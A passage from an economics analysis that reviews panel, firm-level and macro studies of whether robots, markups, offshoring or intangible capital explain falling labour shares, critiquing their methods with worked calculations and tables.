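Industries without robots are a further problem because zero has no logarithm. In the data for the three foreign countries, the lowest value of the logged robot stock is −6.91, the logarithm of 0.001, so Oleš and colleagues apparently replaced zero with one-thousandth of a robot. With this replacement, going from no robots to one raises the logged stock by 6.9, as much as going from one robot to a thousand. At least a quarter of the European observations have densities so low that they must also be replaced zeros. The coefficients may therefore mostly reflect the difference between industries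 with a few robots and those with none.

New Zealand is an odd choice of instrument for the same reason. At least half of its observations are zeros, and three-quarters have about eight robots or fewer.

The best-known panel study of robots, *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), has a related weakness, which is that most industries in it bought few robots and a few bought very many. Graetz and Michaels therefore ranked the observations by robot growth and used the ranks instead of the growth figures. They studied 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it declined.

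Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, reanalysed the same data and found that only the top quarter of observations had substantial robot growth. Manufacturing industries added an average of 1.967 robots per million hours worked, and other industries added 0.084. The 5th and 95th percentiles are equally far from the middle of the ranking, but in actual robot growth the upper distance is almost 90 times as large. The ranking therefore gives the same weight to trivial differences between farming and education as to large differences between food processing and car making.

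When Bekhtiar and colleagues keep only the nine manufacturing industries, the estimated effects on productivity, prices and wages shrink and lose significance. One of the two instruments, a measure of how much reaching and handling an industry's work involved in 1980, should predict more robots because robots do such tasks well. It does so across all 14 industries, but within manufacturing it predicts fewer. With the other instrument and controls for the age and sex of the workforce, a positive effect on productivity reappears, but the effect on wages turns slightly negative. Another version of the paper, *Robots at Work?*, which keeps mining along with manufacturing, finds an effect on labour productivity half as large as in the full sample.

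Acemoglu et al. (2026) list Graetz and Michaels among the studies that found a negative effect of robots on industries' labour shares. Bekhtiar and colleagues' regressions allow a rough check, since the change in the labour share is the change in hourly pay minus the changes in real value added per hour and in the price of value added. The next table makes this calculation, in log points, for the difference between the industries with the least and the most robot growth. It assumes that the price index is suitable for value added and that pay is either in current money or deflated by a national index.

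| Sample and method | Value added per hour | Price | Pay per hour | Implied labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | +66 | −51 | +4 | −12 |
| All industries, industry constants | +27 | −22 | +2 | −3 |
| Manufacturing | +2 | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| Manufacturing, industry constants | +24 | −23 | −1 | −1 |

The labour share appears to fall in the full sample, but most of the fall disappears once each industry has its own constant, and there is almost none within manufacturing. The larger fall seems to come from comparing factories with farms, mines and schools, which differ in many ways besides robots. Bekhtiar and colleagues still trust one instrument, which measures how many hours of work robots could replace. It implies a fall of 25 log points in all industries and 15 in manufacturing, but the manufacturing figure means little because it combines estimates whose standard errors exceed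 40 log points.

Bekhtiar and colleagues also extend the analysis to 2008–2015 and find no significant effects on productivity or prices, and at most a weakly significant rise in wages. Robots may still have had an effect, because these years include the financial crisis and the data cover fewer countries and include fewer controls. But later data have not confirmed the results from 1993–2007, so those results should not be projected forward.

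### Panels with other countries and other measures

*Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on Wages and Labour Income Shares* (Ghodsi, Stehrer and Barišić, 2024) finds that industries with more robots have higher labour shares, the opposite of what Oleš and colleagues find. Spending on information technology has no significant effect. The paper uses a panel of 32 countries and 38 industries from 1996 to 2017, and its estimates also include technology used by an industry's suppliers and customers at home and abroad.

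One possible reason for the opposite sign is reverse causation. Presidente found that countries with higher labour shares in 1994 later added more robots, and an industry where labour is expensive has more to gain from automating. Another possible reason is that Ghodsi and colleagues control for total factor productivity apart from the technologies they measure. If robots raise productivity in ways that this control captures, the robot coefficient leaves out part of their effect. Neither reason is enough to dismiss the result, which shows at the least that not every large panel finds a negative effect on the labour share.

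Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?*, study automation in general, not only robots. Their data cover 28 industries in 18 or 19 rich countries, depending on the version of the paper, and begin in 1970. They measure technical change by total factor productivity growth, with foreign patents and robot adoption as instruments. They find that productivity growth reduced labour's share of value added but not total employment. The effect on labour's share was practically absent in the 1970s and largest in the 2000s.

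The timing agrees well with the American decomposition, in which task content shifted against labour mainly from the late 1990s. Total factor productivity captures software and other machines that the robot counts miss, but it also captures everything else that raises output, such as better management or the closure of weak firms. An error in value added can also produce the result by itself, because overstating value added raises measured productivity and lowers the labour share in the same year. The instruments guard against this error because foreign patents do not depend on mistakes in a country's accounts.

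The main evidence from outside the rich countries is *Diffusion of Industrial Robotics and Inclusive Growth*, by Fu, Bao and colleagues. They compare 74 economies between 2004 and 2016 using national totals, with country and year fixed effects but no instrumental variables. They conclude that robots lower the labour share in developing economies but not in developed ones.

The finding for developing economies rests on 19 observations, because most of the 29 countries lack data on the labour share or on one of the controls. The regression uses these observations to estimate six coefficients as well as country and year fixed effects. The robot coefficient of −36.3 is implausibly large. It implies that doubling the number of robots lowers the labour share by 25 percentage points and tripling it lowers the share by 40 points, when the average share in the developing economies is only about 41%.

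The result also depends on using the previous year's robots. With the current year's, the coefficient is −1.9 with a standard error of 13.7. Fu and colleagues repeat the analysis without China, Japan and South Korea to check that fast-growing robot users do not explain the result. The figures for developing economies are identical, so China, which had more robots than any other country in 2016, was never in this part of the sample. For developed economies, the coefficient on the previous year's robots is close to zero, based on 169 observations. This result is the more useful of the two, though national totals cannot show whether falls in some industries offset rises in others.

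### Patents for automation and AI

Jeong and co-authors have tried to estimate the effects of automation and new human tasks together, which would test both halves of the task model. Their conclusions have changed across several versions of the paper. *Factors Influencing Labor Share* (Baek and Jeong, 2023) argued that automation lowers the labour share, and a version by Baek and Jeong found that new tasks raise it. Jeong, Baek and Peri (2024) continued the project in *Automation, Human Task Innovation, and Labor Share*.

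In the latest version of Jeong's *Automation, Human Task Innovation, and Labor Share*, the abstract and introduction contradict each other. The introduction still describes the effect of new human tasks as dominantly positive and automation's effect as insignificant, while the abstract calls the effect of new tasks "minimal" and automation's effect significantly negative. The results table supports the abstract.

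Jeong studies manufacturing in nine European countries (Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom) between 2005 and 2019. Jeong measures automation using American patents granted to holders in each country, scored by how closely their text resembles a list of words about robots and automation. The instrument combines each country's initial mix of such patents with their later growth among American holders. To measure new tasks, Jeong uses two language models to rate how much thinking each occupation's tasks require and averages the ratings over the workforce.

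If automation patents double over five years, the labour share falls by about 1.4%, with a standard error of 0.7. Without the instrument, the estimated effect is zero. A 10% rise in the thinking score raises the labour share by 0.06%, and the upper end of the usual confidence interval is only about 0.24%.

"Minimal" therefore describes the estimate fairly, but the score is a poor measure of new tasks. It rises when more people work in existing occupations that require a lot of thought, such as law, and it does not count new work that requires less. It also has the same value for all industries in a country in a given year, and so does each instrument as Jeong defines it. The 783 observations therefore contain only about 90 different values of each instrument, from nine countries. The changing conclusions suggest that such data can settle little, and they are not evidence against reinstatement.

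A patent records who invented or owns a technology rather than where it is used, and a robot patented by a German firm may displace work in an Italian factory. Patents also give their owners temporary monopolies, which can raise profits and so lower the labour share even if workers keep all their tasks. Ghodsi and colleagues give this explanation for their finding that patents are associated with higher wages but slightly lower labour shares.

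*AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) applies the patent approach to AI. According to Oleš and colleagues, the paper finds that AI innovation reduced labour's share of regional income by at most 0.31 percentage points from 2000 to 2017. This is less than 0.02 points a year, which is small compared with the changes in national labour shares. *AI innovation linked to a shrinking share of income for European workers* (Kaye) reports that regions with more AI innovation had weaker wage and employment growth, especially in medium- and high-skill work.

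Kaye's article describes this as an effect of rising AI adoption, but a region's AI patents may not reflect how much it uses AI. The data also end five years before the release of ChatGPT and cover a period when few workers used AI directly, so they provide little guidance on the effects of systems that more than a billion people now use.

### From industries to the gap between countries

Even a perfect estimate for industries would not directly give the effect of robots on the gap between countries, because robots can also change the sizes of industries. In the earlier example, manufacturing produced 30% of GDP and its labour share fell from 60% to 57%, while the labour share in services stayed at 65%. If robots cause that fall and the two sectors keep their sizes, the national labour share falls by 0.9 points. If cheaper goods reduce manufacturing to 25% of GDP, the national share falls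 by 0.5 points. If robots instead help the country's factories win export orders and manufacturing grows to 35% of GDP, it falls by 1.3 points.

The panels measure only the effect within each industry, so they miss these shifts between industries. They also miss effects that cross borders. When German factories automate and take customers from Italian ones, industries change size in both countries, although only Germany has more robots. An industry average can also hide opposite changes in firms that buy robots and firms that do not.

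The data allow a rough calculation of the part that arises within industries. In 2014, Germany had 17.1 robots per thousand industrial workers and the United States had 8.4, and the estimates imply very different effects of this gap. The first calculation uses the manufacturing coefficient of 0.75 from Oleš and colleagues, which implies that Germany's higher density, a difference of 0.71 log units, lowers its labour share in industry by about 0.5%.

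A second calculation starts from Jeong's estimate that robots account for 2.8% of the combined cost of labour and robots in manufacturing. If a task's share of spending stays the same when a robot takes it over, all the robots in an average factory have together reduced labour's share by about 2.8% of its level. If the average robot density behind this estimate was between Germany's and America's, the extra 8.7 robots would lower the labour share by 1.4% to 2.9%, or somewhat more if Jeong's figure leaves out installation and programming.

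The third calculation uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of American industries, in which one more robot per thousand workers is associated with a fall in task content of 1.0 to 1.4 log points. The table assumes that industry pays 30% of the national wage bill.

| Estimate | Fall in industry's labour share | Fall in national labour share | Workers' pay replaced by each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
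| Oleš and colleagues | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.6 workers |
| Robot costs from Jeong | 1.4–2.9% | 0.4–0.9% | 2–3 workers |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 9–12% | 2.6–3.7% | 10–14 workers |

A robot that works two or three shifts could plausibly do the work of two or three people. The American estimate in the last column, ten to fourteen people per robot, is hard to believe for the robot alone, so it probably includes the effects of other machines and software that the same industries bought. The estimate from Oleš and colleagues looks too low, perhaps because the robot data involve guesswork and because using logarithms gives a large weight to an industry's first few robots.

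Across the eleven countries in Lábaj and Vitáloš's table, changes in the labour share between 1997 and 2016 had a standard deviation of about 5% of its level. On the middle estimate, a twofold difference in robot density explains a difference of less than 1% in the labour share. Only on the American estimate would robots explain a large part of the differences between countries. Yet the labour share fell by about 5% in both Germany and the United States. If Germany's additional robots lowered its labour share by as much as the American estimate implies, something else must have lowered the American share by almost the same amount.

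## Other causes of a falling labour share

Robots seem too few to account for most of the displacement estimated in the decomposition. Software and other machines may account for more of it, but so may changes unrelated to technology. The decomposition assumes competitive markets, so it has no term for market power or bargaining over profits. It also treats each industry as a single firm.

### What the residual mistakes for displacement

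The furniture maker from the earlier examples has value added of $600,000 and a wage bill of $360,000. Suppose it raises its prices by 3% and loses no customers. Sales rise by $30,000, which increases value added by 5%. The task model leaves out purchased inputs, so this counts as a 5% rise in the markup. The labour share falls from 60% to 57.1% (4.9 log points), although the same people and machines are doing the same work.

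Acemoglu and Restrepo's method would attribute most of this fall to automation. Capital income rises from $240,000 to $270,000, so the inferred rental cost of capital rises by 12.5%. With σ at 0.8, the method attributes about 1 log point of the fall to the apparent price change and the other 3.9 to displacement. It would attribute all 4.9 to displacement if σ were 1, or if the rental cost were calculated from interest rates and machine prices instead of capital income.

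By the same arithmetic, a rise in the average American markup from 10% to about 25% between 1987 and 2017 would have produced the entire 10% net loss of task content reported for those years.

The next table applies the method to other changes, again with σ at 0.8 and a starting labour share of 60%, and leaves out g.

| Change | New labour share | Displacement reported (log points) |
|---|---|---|
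| Markup rises by 5% | 57.1% | 3.9 |
| Employer gains the power to pay 5% less for the same hours | 57.0% | 4.1 |
| Union accepts 10% lower pay and hours stay the same | 54.0% | 8.4 |
| Union accepts 10% lower pay and the firm then chooses its hours | 59.5% | 0 |
| Firms with a 50% labour share grow from 50% to 60% of an industry where the others have a 70% share | 58.0% | 2.7–3.4 |

The second row describes an employer with few local rivals for workers. The next two rows concern workers' rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere. When a union negotiates only the wage, a pay cut makes labour cheaper and the firm uses more of it, so the labour share hardly changes and the substitution term captures any change. When the two sides bargain over both pay and jobs, hours may not change. In that case the pay cut becomes profit, and the method counts it as displacement.

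Automation can also cause workers to lose rents. In a 2024 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms gain most by automating jobs that pay rents, because wages in those jobs are high relative to what the workers could earn elsewhere. A study that treats lost rents and automation as rival explanations could therefore attribute part of automation's effect to the loss of rents.

In the last row of the table, no firm's labour share changes. If the growing firms have a low labour share because they charge high markups, the reported displacement is spurious. If it is low because they use more machines, people do a smaller part of the industry's work than before, even though no firm has automated anything.

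The measured labour share also depends on how statisticians count spending on research, software and design. American statisticians used to count research as a business expense, but since 2013 they have counted it as investment. Suppose $30,000 of the furniture maker's wage bill goes to designers. Under the old rule, its labour share is 60%. The new rule adds the $30,000 design to its output, which lowers the labour share to 57.1%. Statisticians revised earlier years too, so the new rule changes the trend only if such spending has grown relative to output.

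According to the World Economic Forum (2016), intellectual property rose from 8% of American investment in 1947 to 26% in 2013, and the labour share starts falling in 1947 if intellectual property is counted as investment. The national accounts treat all the income from these assets as capital income. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng argue that some of it belongs to labour, because people do the research.

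Changes in American tax and housing cannot fully explain the fall in the labour share. The economist Brent Neiman points out that the share has also fallen outside the United States and among Fortune 500 companies, where those changes matter less. His argument is weaker against intangible capital as an explanation, because large companies also own many patents and much software.

### Changes that do not distort the residual

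The productivity and composition terms capture the effects of trade in finished goods and of shifts of activity between industries, so neither distorts the residual. Offshoring does distort it, as in the example of the furniture maker's upholstery workshop.

Acemoglu and Restrepo add that changes in workers' skills do not distort the residual if the accounts record each industry's pay correctly. Population ageing and the growing number of women in paid work should therefore not distort it either. The substitution term captures changes in the supply of labour or capital, but only to the extent that the value used for σ is correct.

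A change in who earns labour income can be mistaken for evidence of a particular cause, such as automation. Taniguchi and Yamada (2022), in *The Race between Technology and Woman*, study 11 OECD countries between 1980 and 2005 and find that the falling income share of men without a college degree accounts for most of the decline in the labour share. Their number was also falling relative to other workers, which would have reduced their share of income even without automation, although machines may well have replaced such men in factories too.

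### Firms that adopt robots

Firm-level data can show whether the labour share falls in the firms that use robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) follows 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 of them bought robots, but these firms accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. The paper compares firms in the same narrow industry and the same local area, controlling for initial size and productivity.

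The table shows how the robot buyers changed relative to other firms. The labour share is in percentage points and everything else in log points, with standard errors in brackets.

| | All firms count equally | Firms weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | −4.3 (0.9) | −2.7 (1.2) |
| Value added | +20.4 (3.0) | +9.4 (2.5) |
| Hours worked | +10.9 (2.0) | +5.4 (1.7) |
| Value added per hour | +9.5 (1.8) | +4.0 (2.9) |
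| Hourly wage | +0.9 (0.4) | −0.8 (0.8) |

The task model predicts this pattern for automation. Firms that bought robots produced more and employed more people, but a smaller share of their income went to workers. Firms whose competitors bought robots lost jobs, while their labour shares did not change. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that average robot adoption, by firms and their competitors together, was associated with a 3.2% fall in industry employment.

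The comparison does not establish that the robots caused the changes, since firms that expect to grow are more likely to buy them. It also does not rule out higher markups. Among exporters, robot buyers cut their prices by about 1% to 6% relative to other firms, but a firm that cuts prices by 5% when robots reduce its costs by 10% still raises its markup. Some of the fall in the robot buyers' labour share may therefore reflect extra profit, even if robots made that profit possible.

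### Did sales move to firms with low labour shares?

Autor, Dorn and colleagues argued in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that American sales had moved to highly productive firms that pay out little of their value added in wages. They do not give a separate estimate for automation. Their evidence comes from splitting an industry's labour share into two parts:

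Industry's labour share = simple average of firms' labour shares + covariance between firms' labour shares and their sizes

The covariance is negative when large firms have lower labour shares than small ones. In the American data, it accounts for the decline.

Acemoglu and colleagues find the same pattern in French manufacturing but interpret it differently. The labour share fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, while the simple average across firms rose. The covariance between firm size and labour share therefore accounts for more than the whole fall. They attribute about 80% of the change in this covariance to firms that bought robots. These firms were already large and did not start with lower labour shares, but their labour shares then fell relative to the average. Their initial size contributed 2.81 points, while their growth contributed only 0.14.

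The 2.81 points are hard to reconcile with the regression results. Robot buyers produced about a fifth of manufacturing value added, so their labour share would have to fall by roughly 15 points relative to the average firm to contribute that much. The estimates in the table are 2.7 and 4.3 points. The difference probably comes from the comparison group. Most firms in the data have ten workers or fewer, so the simple average mainly describes them. The accounting therefore attributes to robots the whole change in the labour share gap between robot buyers, which are large, and very small firms, whereas the regression compares robot buyers with firms of similar initial size.

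Multiplying the employment-weighted estimate by the robot buyers' share of value added gives a fall of about 0.5 percentage points in the French manufacturing labour share over five years. That would be just over half of the actual decline, but the margin of error runs from about 0.1 to 1.0 points. Manufacturing produces about a tenth of French GDP, so the national effect would be about 0.05 points.

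The role of shifting sales seems to differ between countries. The slides *Disentangling Various Explanations for the Declining Labor Share* (2025) use millions of company records to show that the average company's labour share fell in France but rose in some other countries. In Germany, larger companies, which had lower labour shares, gained weight in the aggregate. The French result conflicts with the rise in the simple average labour share among manufacturers, perhaps because the two datasets cover different years and industries.

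Evidence that sales moved to large firms is compatible with automation. Firms must pay to program and install robots, which is worthwhile only if they produce enough. In France, 13% of the top 1% of firms by sales in their industry bought robots, compared with almost none of the bottom fifth. Automation can thus lower an industry's labour share while the typical firm's labour share stays the same or rises.

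### Spanish firms and multinational takeovers

Leone (2024), in *Multinationals, Robots, and the Labor Share*, uses annual survey data on Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2014 and matches firms that adopted robots with similar firms that had not. The labour share fell by about 2 percentage points after adoption, and the two groups' labour shares had not been diverging beforehand.

Leone measures the labour share differently from the other studies, dividing pay by the sum of pay and purchased inputs. This ratio excludes profits, so it is a better test of the objection that higher markups explain the fall. The furniture maker's price rise would leave it at 47.4%. But the ratio is very sensitive to outsourcing. If the furniture maker closed its upholstery workshop and bought the covers abroad, as in the earlier example, the ratio would fall to 35.9%. The Spanish result is therefore good evidence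 that higher markups are not the only reason labour shares fall at firms with robots, but weaker evidence that robots replaced the labour.

The fall in the labour share after robot adoption barely changes when Leone controls for capital per worker, research spending, exports, productivity and a price index, which is only a rough proxy for market power. None of these directly measures how much work the firm had contracted out, and Leone mentions other research suggesting that firms often automate and move work abroad at the same time.

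Leone also follows 102 Spanish firms after foreign multinationals bought them. Their labour shares fell by about 4 percentage points, and their chance of using robots rose by 10 percentage points. They seem to have adopted robots mainly because the parent company's export network gave them more customers and so a reason to expand production. The labour share fell because spending on purchased inputs rose by 26%, while employment rose by 11%. It also fell when Leone divided pay by value added.

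According to Leone, robots that firms adopted because of a takeover explain about a third of the effect of multinationals on the Spanish manufacturing labour share. The firm-level estimates imply a much smaller share. If takeovers raise the chance of having robots by 10 percentage points, and robots lower the labour share by 2 points, the average effect through robots is 0.2 points, a twentieth of the 4-point fall. For robots to explain a third of the fall, each adoption would have to lower the labour share by about 13 points.

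Leone's figures for the whole of manufacturing are inconsistent. Leone estimates that without multinationals, the decline in the labour share would have been 8%, or 1.5 percentage points, smaller. This implies a total decline of 19 points, which is more than the fall in either domestic firms (5 points) or the firms that multinationals bought (17 points). The firm-level results are more credible, and they suggest that foreign takeovers lower the labour share mostly in ways that do not involve robots.

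### Profits or the cost of capital

Simcha Barkai (2020) argues that the income workers lost did not go to the owners of machines, as it should have if machines had simply replaced workers. Barkai splits the income left after wages into pure profit and the cost of capital, which is what it would cost to finance and replace the capital stock. In the United States, the cost of capital fell as a share of income while pure profit rose substantially. Barkai does not estimate the effect of automation separately, but the result favours market power as the explanation.

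The split between capital costs and profit depends on a capital stock and a rate of return that nobody observes directly. Suppose value added is 100, workers receive 55, and statisticians record a capital stock of 300 that costs 8% a year. Capital then costs 24, leaving a profit of 21. If the statisticians missed 100 of software, designs and other intangible capital, the cost is 32 and profit is 13. If the true annual cost is also 11% instead of 8%, profit falls to 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman therefore call the unexplained income "factorless" and argue that it may reflect such errors instead of profit.

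Phillips reports an analysis by the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital in American non-financial companies in 2026 is high by historical standards, having moved to a higher level around the pandemic. In the task model, automation can also raise the return on capital until firms have built enough capital to bring it back down. But new machines normally spread over years, so higher markups or weaker bargaining power among workers are a better fit for a sudden rise.

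### Estimating four causes from American data

Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, try to separate automation from three other causes in one statistical model. They use quarterly American data from 1983 to 2018 on GDP, hourly wages, hours worked and profits. The model attributes unexpected movements in these series to whichever cause is expected to produce the pattern seen four years later. The table shows the expected patterns, and a dash means that the model imposes no direction.

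| Cause | GDP | Wages | Hours | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker bargaining power of workers | up | down | up | – |
| Automation | up | down | down | – |
| Lower markups | up | up | – | down |
| Cheaper machines and other investment goods | up | up | – | up |

Each pattern also applies in reverse, so higher markups mean lower GDP, lower wages and higher profits. On this basis, automation accounts for at least half of the variation in the labour share, and for more than 80% in the short run. Markups are the second-largest cause and matter more after 2009. Workers' bargaining power has only short-lived effects. Cheaper investment goods, if anything, raised the labour share slightly, which suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below 1.

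Of the studies that compare several causes, this one most favours automation as an explanation, partly because of how it defines the causes. Events that the model classifies as automation lower wages and hours while raising output, so they must all reduce the labour share at the four-year mark. The other causes move wages, hours and output in ways that partly offset each other in the labour share.

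Bergholt and colleagues acknowledge that the model will count as automation any omitted cause that produces the same pattern. Offshoring could be one such cause, if it raises profits and output at home while lowering wages and hours. Growing employer power over wages would more likely appear as a higher markup, because it leads employers to hire fewer people and produce less.

The definitions can also make automation look less important than it was. When highly productive machines raise wages, as the task model showed they can, this statistical model would attribute their effects to cheaper investment goods or lower markups. When Bergholt and colleagues require capital and labour to be easy substitutes, markups account for about half of the variation after ten years. The evidence that both automation and markups matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much each contributes.

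Bazot and Guerreiro (2025), in *A decomposition of the labor share decline in the US business sector*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They separate task displacement from the rents that go to labour, the rents that go to capital, and ordinary substitution. Over the past three decades, displacement and a transfer of rents from workers to capital owners were the main causes of the fall in the labour share, and substitution had no lasting effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo's original method would have counted much of that transfer as displacement.

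### Technology and market distortions in 29 countries

Countries differ in how far technology seems to explain their labour shares. Del Río and Rebelo, in *OECD labour share trends* (2025), study 29 countries and use the standard model with factor-augmenting technology. The change in the labour share is

d ln s = (1 − s) × [(1 − σ)/σ] × (growth of capital per unit of labour − g) − d ln μ

As before, g is the growth of labour's productivity relative to capital's. The labour wedge, μ, is the gap between what the last unit of work adds to output and what the firm pays for it. It includes markups, taxes and the costs of changing the workforce, so it combines several of the other causes in this section.

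The estimated σ is below 1 in every country. More capital per worker then raises the labour share, while a positive g lowers it. The table shows the contributions for some of the countries in percent a year. The periods differ between countries, and rounding affects some of the totals. (The figures are four times the quarterly rates in the study's tables, which its introduction describes as annual.)

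| Country | Labour share | More capital per worker | Technology | Labour wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| United Kingdom | +0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Germany | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| France | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Italy | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Spain | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Sweden | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Average of 29 | −0.2 | +1.2 | −1.4 | 0.0 |

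Del Río and Rebelo conclude that technology was the common cause of falling labour shares and that the wedge contributed almost nothing on average. Their method makes this conclusion likely because they estimate a constant rate of technical change for each country and calculate the wedge as whatever remains. It would therefore attribute steadily rising markups to technology. Like the American decomposition, it also counts profits as part of the rental cost of capital.

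The study does not estimate the effect of automation separately. In its model, moving a task to a machine can only appear as a change in the productivity of capital or labour. The results suggest that capital became less productive in most of the countries. Automation is a more natural explanation for this than machines getting worse, since an industry that uses machines for more of its work needs more capital to produce the same output. Errors in measuring the capital stock could also produce this result.

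The wedge matters more for the timing of changes in the labour share than for the average change. The technology model closely follows the trend in the labour share in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Spain and several smaller countries, but explains almost none of it in Germany. The German labour share fell sharply from about 2000 to 2008 and recovered the following year. Firms rarely move tasks from machines back to workers so quickly, so wage restraint, a recession that cut profits, or changes in markups are more plausible causes. A model with a constant rate of technical change will fit best where the labour share moved steadily in one direction, whatever the cause.

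Del Río and Rebelo find that the wedge in the United States rose in the 2000s but fell from about 2012, which helped to stop the decline in the labour share. Other research conflicts with this timing. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger find that markups have risen since the early 1980s, and faster since the financial crisis. Bergholt and colleagues also give markups a larger role after 2009. Economists therefore disagree about whether market power rose or fell in the 2010s, and by how much.

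Intangible capital can distort comparisons between countries, as it does for Ireland, where the labour share fell by more than 26 percentage points after 1995, the largest drop among the 29 countries. Multinationals moved patents and other intellectual property there, partly for tax reasons, and the income from these assets raised Irish value added without creating many jobs there. A decomposition that ignored this would show very large displacement.

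Investment in digital technology is also a poor proxy for automation. Stehrer (2022), in *The Impact of ICT and Intangible Capital Accumulation on Labour Demand Growth*, finds that investment in computers, communications equipment and software generally had no significant effect on labour's share of income in the European Union, and in some cases had a small positive one. Intangible investment was associated with faster growth in labour demand. A computer may help an employee or take over the employee's tasks, and the capital accounts record the purchase the same way in both cases.

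### How far the defence goes

Acemoglu and Restrepo respond to the objection about bargaining by saying that their method only requires firms to be on their labour demand curve. This is a good answer where unions negotiate pay and employers choose hours. In that case, weaker unions could not have caused much of the residual.

The answer does not hold when employers and workers also bargain over jobs, or when employers gain power over local workers' pay. It also does not cover markups. Acemoglu and Restrepo leave these problems to later work.

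Their other defence is that the residual correlates with independent measures of automation, and these correlations mostly survive controls for manufacturing and trade. If markups had risen in industries regardless of how much they automated, these correlations would not appear. But none of the controls measures markups, employer power or lost rents. Robot buyers tend to be large firms, so industries with many robots may also be those where a few firms have gained market power.

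Markups can be controlled for directly. De Nardis and Parente's European study subtracts a rough measure of them and still finds a loss of task content in all four countries. No equally direct test exists for employers' power over wages.
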